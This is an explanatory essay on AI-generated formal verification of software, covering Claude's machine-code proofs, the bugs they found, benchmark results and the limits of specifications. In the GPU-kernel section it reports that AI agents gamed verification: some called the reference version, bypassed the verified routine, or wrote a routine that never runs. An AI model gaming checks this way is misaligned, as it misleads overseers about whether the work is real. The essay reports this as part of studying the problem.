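The proof may be missing a step. For example, an earlier function may reject any picture more than 10,000 pixels wide or high, so width times height is at most 100 million, far below 2³². Claude can prove that the earlier function enforces this limit and use that result here.

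If no earlier function limits the size, the library has a bug. A picture with a width of 641 and a height of 6,700,417 exposes it. The product is 2³² + 1, so n is 1. A file that declares these dimensions but contains only one pixel passes the check in line 2, and the library reserves one byte. It then tries to copy a row of 641 bytes into that byte and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Rejecting any picture whose true product is too large fixes the bug and makes the missing fact easy to prove.

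If a fuzzer chose both numbers at random for a one-pixel file, the file would pass the check about once in 8.6 billion attempts. The fuzzing of lean-zip in April made 106 million attempts. Real fuzzers do better than chance because they keep inputs that reach new code and vary them, but they can still miss a bug like this for years. A proof can't be completed without addressing the bug at line 4.

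### Why the proofs are so long

Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs fill about 180 million lines of Rocq. They average about 750,000 lines per entry point, and together they are more than ten times as long as the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November. According to EconoTimes, the work took a few weeks.

One of the smaller examples is an entry point in cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON data. The entry point has 391 lines of code, and Anthropic says its proof is about 630,000 lines long. That is roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4 and about 240 for xv6.

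The comparison is a little unfair, because the theorem covers much more than those 391 lines. It covers the whole process, from when Linux starts the program until the program exits. Before the test begins, start-up code from the standard C library prepares the program's memory. The test then relies on other functions from that library, for example to reserve memory or compare text. An error in any of this code could crash the program, so the proof has to cover all of it.

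The Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions. The entire xv6 kernel compiles to only 8,725 instructions, so a few hundred lines of C can account for only a small part of a program that size. These proofs have about 33 lines per instruction, compared with more than 180 for xv6, which makes sense because the xv6 proof also had to handle eight processor cores, devices and power failures. The packet filters of 1996 were much smaller, with at most 47 instructions and no loops.

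Machine code also lacks much of the structure that makes C easier to reason about. In C, changing one variable usually leaves the others alone, and a proof can often assume this. Machine code has only registers and numbered memory locations. Whenever an instruction writes to memory, the proof has to show that it does not overwrite something else the program needs, such as the current function's return address.

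Loops add more work. The following six RISC-V instructions copy a2 bytes from the address in a1 to the address in a0:

1. t0 := the byte at a1
2. the byte at a0 := t0
3. a0 := a0 + 1
4. a1 := a1 + 1
5. a2 := a2 − 1
6. if a2 is not 0, go to line 1

Suppose the registers start with the values d, s and n. The proof needs a loop invariant that describes the state at the start of each pass. After k passes, it is:

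*a0 = d + k, a1 = s + k and a2 = n − k; the first k bytes at d are copies of the first k bytes at s; and no other memory has changed.*

The proof must show that each pass preserves this, and that the addresses from s to s + n − 1 are readable and those from d to d + n − 1 are writable. The two blocks must not overlap in a way that makes the loop overwrite bytes before copying them. n must also not be 0. If it is, line 5 turns it into the largest number the register can hold, and the loop keeps copying until the program crashes. Every piece of code that uses the loop therefore needs its own proof that n is at least 1.

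A statically linked program contains its own copy of each library function it uses. The copies may be at different addresses in different programs, so a proof about one copy applies to the others only if it is stated for any address. Nobody has to read these proofs, so there is little reason to make them short.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and security vulnerabilities. One vulnerability, CVE-2026-56132, was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the library overflow a buffer, as in the picture example.

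Finding these bugs is probably the most useful result of the work so far. A theorem about a RISC-V program doesn't directly apply to the version on a laptop, but fixing the source code protects everyone who compiles it, on any processor. The number of bugs also shows how much years of fuzzing can miss, but some may matter little in practice, because a proof has to rule out even crashes that would hardly ever happen.

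Anthropic and Theorem compared testing with proof more directly by planting seven bugs in a Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code. Testing missed five of them, and the proof caught all seven.

According to OpenNET, the project's interpreter is written in Rust and handles part of the Python language. It has a proof in Verus that it behaves like CPython, the standard interpreter. Verification caught all seven bugs planted in the program, which shows that the specification was strict enough to forbid them. Fonseca and colleagues applied the same kind of test to IronFleet. Seven bugs are too few to establish a detection rate, and planting bugs in the program does not reveal mistakes in the specification or in Verus.

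Testing is the better way to find mistakes in the specification, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. That leaves about 850 programs, and OpenNET says the differences were known edge cases.

### zlib in the Linux kernel

Claude proved that the Linux kernel's existing version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. In an earlier project, Claude had rewritten zlib as lean-zip.

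This is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. RFC 1950 specifies a short header, then the compressed data, then a four-byte checksum. The first two bytes of the header, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. Many zlib files begin with the bytes 78 9C, for example, which make the number 30,876, or 31 × 996. The checksum, Adler-32, uses two running totals that start at

*A = 1 and B = 0.*

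The program adds each byte of the original data to A, then adds the new A to B, keeping only the remainder of each sum after division by 65,521. For the single letter "a", whose code is 97, both totals end at 98. After decompressing the data, a program calculates the totals again and compares them with the stored ones.

A decompressor that ignored the checksum would not crash because of it, but would return damaged data without a warning. The no-crash theorem permits this, but RFC 1950 requires a decompressor to report an error.

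The standard also guards against a weakness in lean-zip's main theorem, which holds even if the compressor and decompressor share a mistake about the format. The specification comes from RFC 1950, which predates both Claude and the Linux version of the code. A person still has to compare the formal version with the published text, but only once for the many programs that use the standard.

### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

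A JSON library that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy a no-crash theorem, as long as the test contained no assertion about the result. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) covers errors of this kind, which it calls logic bugs and defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. It notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Usually nobody has written the rules down, so there is nothing to convert into a theorem. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

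The proofs also cover only the code the tests reach. The 123 libraries average fewer than two proven entry points each, and a typical library offers many more functions than two tests can call. The theorem does not cover a program that calls the same functions in a different order or with settings the test never uses. A web server that calls a library thousands of times without restarting may also fail in ways that a process with one input does not, for example by leaking a little memory on each call.

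The size limit matters too. Suppose a library uses a 32-bit number to count the bytes it has read. The count wraps around to 0 after about 4.3 billion bytes, and the library may then crash. No input smaller than 64 MB can cause this, so the theorem would still be true.

Other limits come from the model of the computer. It covers only single-threaded programs, so the proofs don't rule out crashes that occur when two threads change the same data at once. It also gives the program a fixed amount of memory, and a program that runs safely within that amount might behave differently on a machine with less. The program must be statically linked, with all its code in one file. Most Linux programs load shared libraries when they start, which is how the XZ backdoor got into sshd. OpenNET adds that the model leaves out hardware faults.

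Within those limits, the model still has to describe Linux correctly. For example, when a program asks for 1,000 bytes from a file or network connection, Linux may return only 600. If the model always returned all 1,000, a program that crashed after receiving 600 could still have a valid proof. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the independent commentator Keles (2026) approves of proofs about machine code because they remove the compiler from the trusted base and let one machine model serve many programming languages. But he considers the remaining trusted base huge, since it includes descriptions of the processor and a Linux process, both of which need further testing.

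Keles also objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and would prefer people to name the properties they verified. He argues that when a proof took experts years, readers could assume the property was not trivial, because the experts' reputations were at stake. Other researchers also reviewed the work and built on it. AI now produces far more proofs than these checks can cover. His advice suits this project, because the theorems show only that 239 test programs, in one model of a RISC-V computer, do not fail on inputs below a certain size, while "Claude verified 123 libraries" suggests that the libraries are correct.

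### Binaries for Arm and x86

Hardly anyone runs these libraries on RISC-V. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people use them on Arm or x86 processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Their own programs used musl, a simpler C library.

A theorem about a RISC-V binary does not carry over to binaries for other processors, because compiling for them produces different machine code. If the source has undefined behaviour, the result may be harmless on one processor and dangerous on another. The proofs are still good evidence about the source code, since most errors like the one in the picture library would appear on every processor. But a user who wants a guarantee needs a proof about the binary they run.

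Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why this is harder on x86. The instruction set is much more complex, and glibc does far more before a program's main function begins. A plain C program on x86 with glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions in this phase as one on RISC-V with musl. Even comparing two pieces of text is complicated:

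| Text-comparison function | Instructions | Jumps | Return points |
|---|---|---|---|
| musl on RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| glibc on x86, version for one processor | 316 | 45 | 12 |

glibc contains several versions of this function and chooses one when the program starts, depending on the processor. The start-up code also calls the function, so a proof about even the smallest program has to include it.

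Leip's team at the security companies Zellic and V12 began in mid-September and announced its first result on 30 October. The team proved in Lean that a security property holds for every complete run of one x86 program with glibc. The theorem assumes that the program runs on the exact processor of the team's test machine and that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory. It allows the program to crash during start-up but restricts what the program may do before crashing. Like the RISC-V proofs, it covers only a single thread and static linking.

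Researchers at Google have proved much stronger properties for Arm code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that verified parts of libsignal, the library behind the encrypted messaging service Signal. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which allows a conversation to become secure again after such a theft. The agents proved these properties of the unmodified library's Arm machine code in about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

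The tradeoff was a much more demanding specification. A fuzz test already comes with the library, but nobody could turn one into a definition of forward secrecy. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications in Lean, and other agents then had to prove the approved versions. Users have to trust the specifications and the description of the Arm processor, which together take up about 26,000 lines. The theorem about xv6's console requires them to trust about the same number.

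### What outsiders can recheck

Anthropic did not publish all 239 proofs. EconoTimes reports that the company was publishing selected materials, including proofs for entry points that needed no code changes, specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. Anthropic invited others to check the materials.

An outsider can check a published proof on their own computer with Rocq's proof checker and list the axioms the proof assumes. They can then read the specification and compare it with the library's fuzz test. They also have to confirm that the machine code in the theorem came from the library's official source, for example by repeating the build. Each entry point has a separate theorem, so different people can check different proofs and nobody has to process all 180 million lines.

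They should use a version of Rocq that fixes the soundness bugs Stérin found in March. There is no sign that Claude relied on such a bug here, but the fixed version would reject a proof that did.

Anthropic has not released the proofs for entry points where Claude had to patch the library. Those proofs are about the patched code, so they guarantee nothing to anyone still using the old version. Publishing them early could lead attackers to bugs that many users have not yet fixed, which may be why Anthropic held them back. Until it releases them, readers have to trust Anthropic that the proofs exist and that Rocq accepted them, although a proof should make trusting its author unnecessary.

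The specifications that Claude could not prove are also useful to outsiders. They help show how often the method fails, which the 239 entry points don't show because they are all successes. Anyone with a different AI model can also try to prove them, and Rocq can check the resulting proofs, so nobody has to trust that model.

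## How much AI-written software could be relied on this way

Claude could prove that 123 libraries don't crash partly because their fuzz tests were already most of a specification. Most software comes with nothing so convenient. A proof lets a user ignore a program's author only if the user can judge the specification, so the argument works best where the specification is shorter and easier to judge than the code. On this test, software falls into four groups:

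| Kind of software | Example | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a simple reference version | Fast matrix multiplication | A formula, or a short, slow program |
| Code with a published standard | A program that runs RISC-V instructions | A formal version of the standard |
| Code with only general properties | A picture viewer | A list of things the program must never do |
| Code whose purpose resists formal statement | An online shop's delivery charges | The behaviour itself |

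Large programs usually contain parts from several of these groups.

### Code with a simple reference version

Much fast code computes something simple in a complicated way. A hash table, for example, should give the same answers as a plain list of names and values. Each entry in the product of two matrices has a one-line definition:

*C[i, j] = A[i, 1] × B[1, j] + … + A[i, K] × B[K, j]*

A version for a graphics processor (GPU) splits the matrices into tiles and coordinates thousands of threads that share memory. GPU programmers call such a routine a kernel, though it is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. AI now writes many of these kernels, and developers usually judge them by testing.

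Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, examined the tests in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 GPU programming tasks for AI. One task is softmax, which turns a row of N numbers into N positive numbers that add up to 1:

*yᵢ = e^xᵢ ÷ (e^x₁ + … + e^x_N)*

A routine that fills the output with zeros passes KernelBench's test of softmax, which divides e raised to each number in a row by the sum of those powers. The test uses rows of 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. Each power is therefore between 1 and e, so the sum is at least 393,216 and every correct output is below e ÷ 393,216, or about 0.000007. The test tolerates errors of 0.0001. KernelBench also accepted a routine that skipped half the outputs and one that stored every output one place too far to the right.

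The tests also rejected correct code. A textbook routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector differed from the reference by up to 53.5 because it added about a million products in a different order, which led to different rounding errors.

Other researchers have had similar trouble with such tests. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) leaves out four of the first 60 KernelBench tasks because passing them shows so little. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports an audit of AI-written routines that had passed another system's tests. The audit found that 39.5 percent of them had errors that no rounding tolerance could account for.

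Martínez and Sorensen then used Claude agents to produce verified versions of all 100 Level 1 tasks, which are single operations. The agents wrote them in Kuiper, a framework that rules out memory errors and data races. In a data race, the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first. Kuiper translates the proven program into CUDA, the usual language for NVIDIA's GPUs. Once the agents had proved some general building blocks, similar tasks became easy. After they verified the first of four related error measures, the other three took about 60 lines each.

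A minority of the specifications (14 according to the paper's text, 22 according to its table) fix the output exactly. The rest ignore rounding and require only that the algebra be right. The textbook routine that failed the test and a version that passes by compensating for rounding errors both meet the same specification. The proof therefore rules out the shifted outputs and the zeros but not an inaccurate sum, which a test can still reveal.

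A few technical lemmas in the proofs remain unproven, most of the routines are slower than they could be, and users have to trust Kuiper's solver and translator as well as the GPU compiler. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) adds that Kuiper doesn't rule out deadlock, in which threads wait for one another forever.

At first, the agents also cheated: some of their solutions called the reference version, and others bypassed the verified routine. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes models that wrote a CUDA routine and never called it. A proof about a routine that never runs is valid but useless, so Martínez and Sorensen banned these tricks and had a person review every solution.

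A reference version doesn't always save much reading. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses a number's digits and returns 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. The code repeatedly removes the last digit and appends it to the result. The specification uses numbers of unlimited size, so the reader doesn't have to think about overflow inside the loop, but its steps are nearly the same.

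### Code with a published standard

Experts have often already agreed on how a parser, a network protocol or an encryption method should behave, but somebody still has to turn the standard into a formal specification.

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an AI agent the published descriptions of 47 RISC-V instructions and asked it to write an interpreter, a program that carries out those instructions on another kind of computer. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, finished within 30 minutes without human help. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs. A tool converted the code into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unproven lines for input and output. The interpreter passed 265 AI-written tests and did not crash during 12 hours of fuzzing.

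The AI wrote the specifications too, and nobody reviewed them. One instruction jumps to an address calculated by adding an offset to the value in a register. The code and the theorem about the address share a helper function, which extends the 12-bit offset to 32 bits and preserves its sign. If the function ignored the sign, it would turn an offset of −4 into 4,092, and the program would jump 4,096 bytes too far. The theorem would still hold, because it would contain the same mistake.

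Using RISC-V's official formal specification, which the xv6 proof relies on, would have avoided this problem. A proof that the interpreter refines that specification would check the AI's code against something the AI did not write.

A standard can require something harmful, as Dual_EC did. It may also not define how a program should respond to input that breaks its rules, which programs that read email or PDF files often have to accept.

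### Code with only general properties

A user can require that a picture viewer never crash, never write outside its own memory, open only the pictures the user selects, and never use the network, even though no formula defines what makes a picture viewer good. This list stays the same length however large the viewer becomes, and it applies to thousands of other programs. It depends on a much longer description of the operating system, but all those programs can share that description.

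General properties are often easier to prove than full correctness. Martínez and Sorensen cite ProofWright, a system in which AI annotates existing CUDA code for a verifier. It proved 74 percent of the Level 1 routines free of memory errors and data races, but it could prove that the results matched the reference for only 14 percent.

The guarantee is weaker too, since the list doesn't require the viewer to display the right picture. A sandbox can also block forbidden access without any proof. Proofs are most useful where run-time checks would be too slow, as with the packet filters of 1996, or where stopping the program would be dangerous.

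### Code whose purpose resists formal statement

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders over £50. Somebody has to decide whether the £50 minimum applies before or after discounts, and what happens if the customer returns half the order. As De Millo and colleagues warned in 1979, a complete specification would be about as long as the code and would change just as often. Nobody can write a specification at all for a screen layout that people find easy to use, or for a neural network that recognises tumours in scans. Developers train such a network because they can't write down the rule it should follow.

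Parts of these systems can still have specifications. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small banking program that must give every new account a balance of zero. The shop can require that its software never charge a customer twice for one order. The GPU routines that run the tumour detector have simple reference versions that can serve as specifications, even though nobody can specify the detector's answers.

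### Current success rates

The 2025 success rates in *A benchmark for vericoding* are out of date. A newer benchmark, VeriContest, contains 1,007 competition problems in Rust, with specifications reviewed by experts. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved supplied code correct on the first attempt in 13.95 percent of cases. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues at the verification company Asymptotic had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,007 programs correct in Lean. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof.

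Claude could make up to 40 attempts at each theorem, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Claude the benchmark's original task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 49, with up to ten attempts at each. It may have seen those published proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) obtained similar results in November with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download. One of the tests was *AlgoVeri*, in which AI has to write both programs and proofs for 77 classical algorithms, given their specifications. Eureka solved all 77 at an average cost of nine cents each, including failed attempts.

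| Benchmark | AI writes | Earlier result | Result in October or November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | Code and proof | 40.3% (in Dafny) | 77 of 77 (in Lean) |
| VERINA, 189 small programs | Proof | 68.8% | 188 of 189 |
| NTP4VC, 600 conditions from program verifiers | Proof | 3.0% | 585 of 600 |
| VeriContest, 1,007 competition problems | Proof | 13.95% | 1,007 of 1,007 |

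Eureka proved that the one remaining VERINA statement was false because it lacked a necessary assumption. It also disproved nine of the 15 remaining NTP4VC conditions. Even small models can now do some of this work. A forum post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, reports that a model running on a desktop computer solved 25 of 26 tasks in SPARK, a language for safety-critical software.

All these tasks supplied the specification. VeriContest also tests whether AI can write one from an ordinary description of the problem. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92 percent of the descriptions but correct specifications for only 48 percent. It produced a correct specification, code and proof together for 5 percent.

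Whole projects are harder too. Vero contains 43 multi-file projects with 2,705 specifications in total. In August 2026, the best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. The agents could usually prove individual statements, but they failed to find the general facts that many of the remaining proofs depended on. Agents would probably do better with newer models and more time, since Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries took weeks.

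*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, OSDI, July 2026) describes a system that proves theorems from the seL4 project. A small language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on other seL4 proofs, suggests one step at a time, and Isabelle's tools discard steps that lead to false or repeated goals. The system proved 77.6 percent of the theorems, but many of the theorems had very short proofs. It proved only about 20 percent of the 393 theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved accounted for 36 percent of the original proof text. The system wrote neither code nor specifications, and because its model is small, its score is weak evidence of what the largest models could do.

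### What limits use once proofs are cheap

Writing a specification can take far less work than a proof. In *OSVBENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues cite 7 person-months for specifying seL4 and 11 person-years for verifying it. They also tested whether AI could write specifications for another operating system from a description and the code, which sometimes contained a deliberate bug. The best model succeeded on 63 percent of tasks when the code was correct, but on only 41 to 53 percent when it was not, depending on the type of bug. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the drop still illustrates the danger of deriving a specification from the code it is meant to check.

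Checking time matters little for small programs but more for large projects. In Eureka's single-agent runs, Lean took 9 percent of the time and the language model took 86 percent. In one part of the larger seL4 project, He and colleagues found that a single proof step could take more than a minute because Isabelle had to process so much other material first. They reduced the delay by storing earlier results.

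Proofs also need maintenance. If the code changes but the specification doesn't, an AI can repair the proof without anyone reading it, as Claude did 26 times when changes to xv6 moved addresses in the binary. But Ye and colleagues found that when agents rewrote a function, they sometimes broke proofs in other parts of the project. Nearly all the completed Vero projects had lemmas that supported several specifications, which saves work but means that several proofs can break if one lemma stops being true. Vero doesn't test maintenance, but Ye and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks could.

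When the specification changes, a person has to review it again. A compression format may stay the same for decades, while a shop may change its delivery rules every month, so making proofs easier to produce helps the shop much less.

Customers and regulators also have to decide what counts as evidence. Serbanuta and colleagues argue that anyone can recheck a Lean proof, whereas nobody can recheck the solver's result from Verus outside Verus. This is an advantage for Lean, but a Lean proof about Rust code also depends on the translation from Rust to Lean. Asymptotic compared the translated programs with the originals on 19,555 test cases and found no differences. For 27 problems, it had to alter the code or specification before translation. A customer would have to accept the translation and any such changes as well as the proof.

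The word "verified" can also mean very different things. *LARK* (2026) describes Volta, a verifier that compares a GPU routine with another low-level routine, so a match shows the first is correct only if the second is. In Volta's published evaluation, the comparison covered only the first two blocks of threads, so the result extends to the rest only if every block behaves alike. A regulator can rerun a proof checker in an afternoon, but experts still have to decide whether the theorem covers the dangers that matter.

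### Optimistic and sceptical estimates

Rapid progress is one reason for optimism. In May the best models could not prove the VeriContest programs correct, but by October a proof cost about a dollar. Kleppmann's prediction that AI would make verification cheap has already come true for small programs with given specifications. The results for whole projects mostly come from older or smaller models with limited running times, so they may understate what is now possible. One formal version of a standard can also serve every program that implements it, and one proven library can serve millions of users. Developers can redesign software to make it easier to prove, as Fang and Xiong's agent did by leaving only 88 lines of its interpreter's C++ outside the proven part.

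Sceptics can reply that the benchmarks select the easiest cases. Classical algorithms have textbook definitions, and competition problems are defined precisely so that judges can mark the answers, but most programmers get vague requests. The best agent in Vero failed to finish 16 of the 43 projects even though it had every specification. Proven code may also be slower. Most of the Kuiper routines were slower, and some agents in Vero replaced efficient algorithms with simpler ones that were easier to prove correct.

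None of these studies measures how much software belongs to each group, so any estimate is a judgement. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a fifth of newly written code could have a full specification that is shorter and easier to judge than the code. Most of the rest could have proofs of general properties, such as memory safety. The share would be higher if measured by the damage errors can do rather than by lines of code, because encryption, parsers and operating systems handle input from attackers and usually have standards or reference versions. Better AI could raise both figures by making specifications easier to write and understand, but the shop would still have to decide whether a £55 order with a £10 discount gets free delivery.
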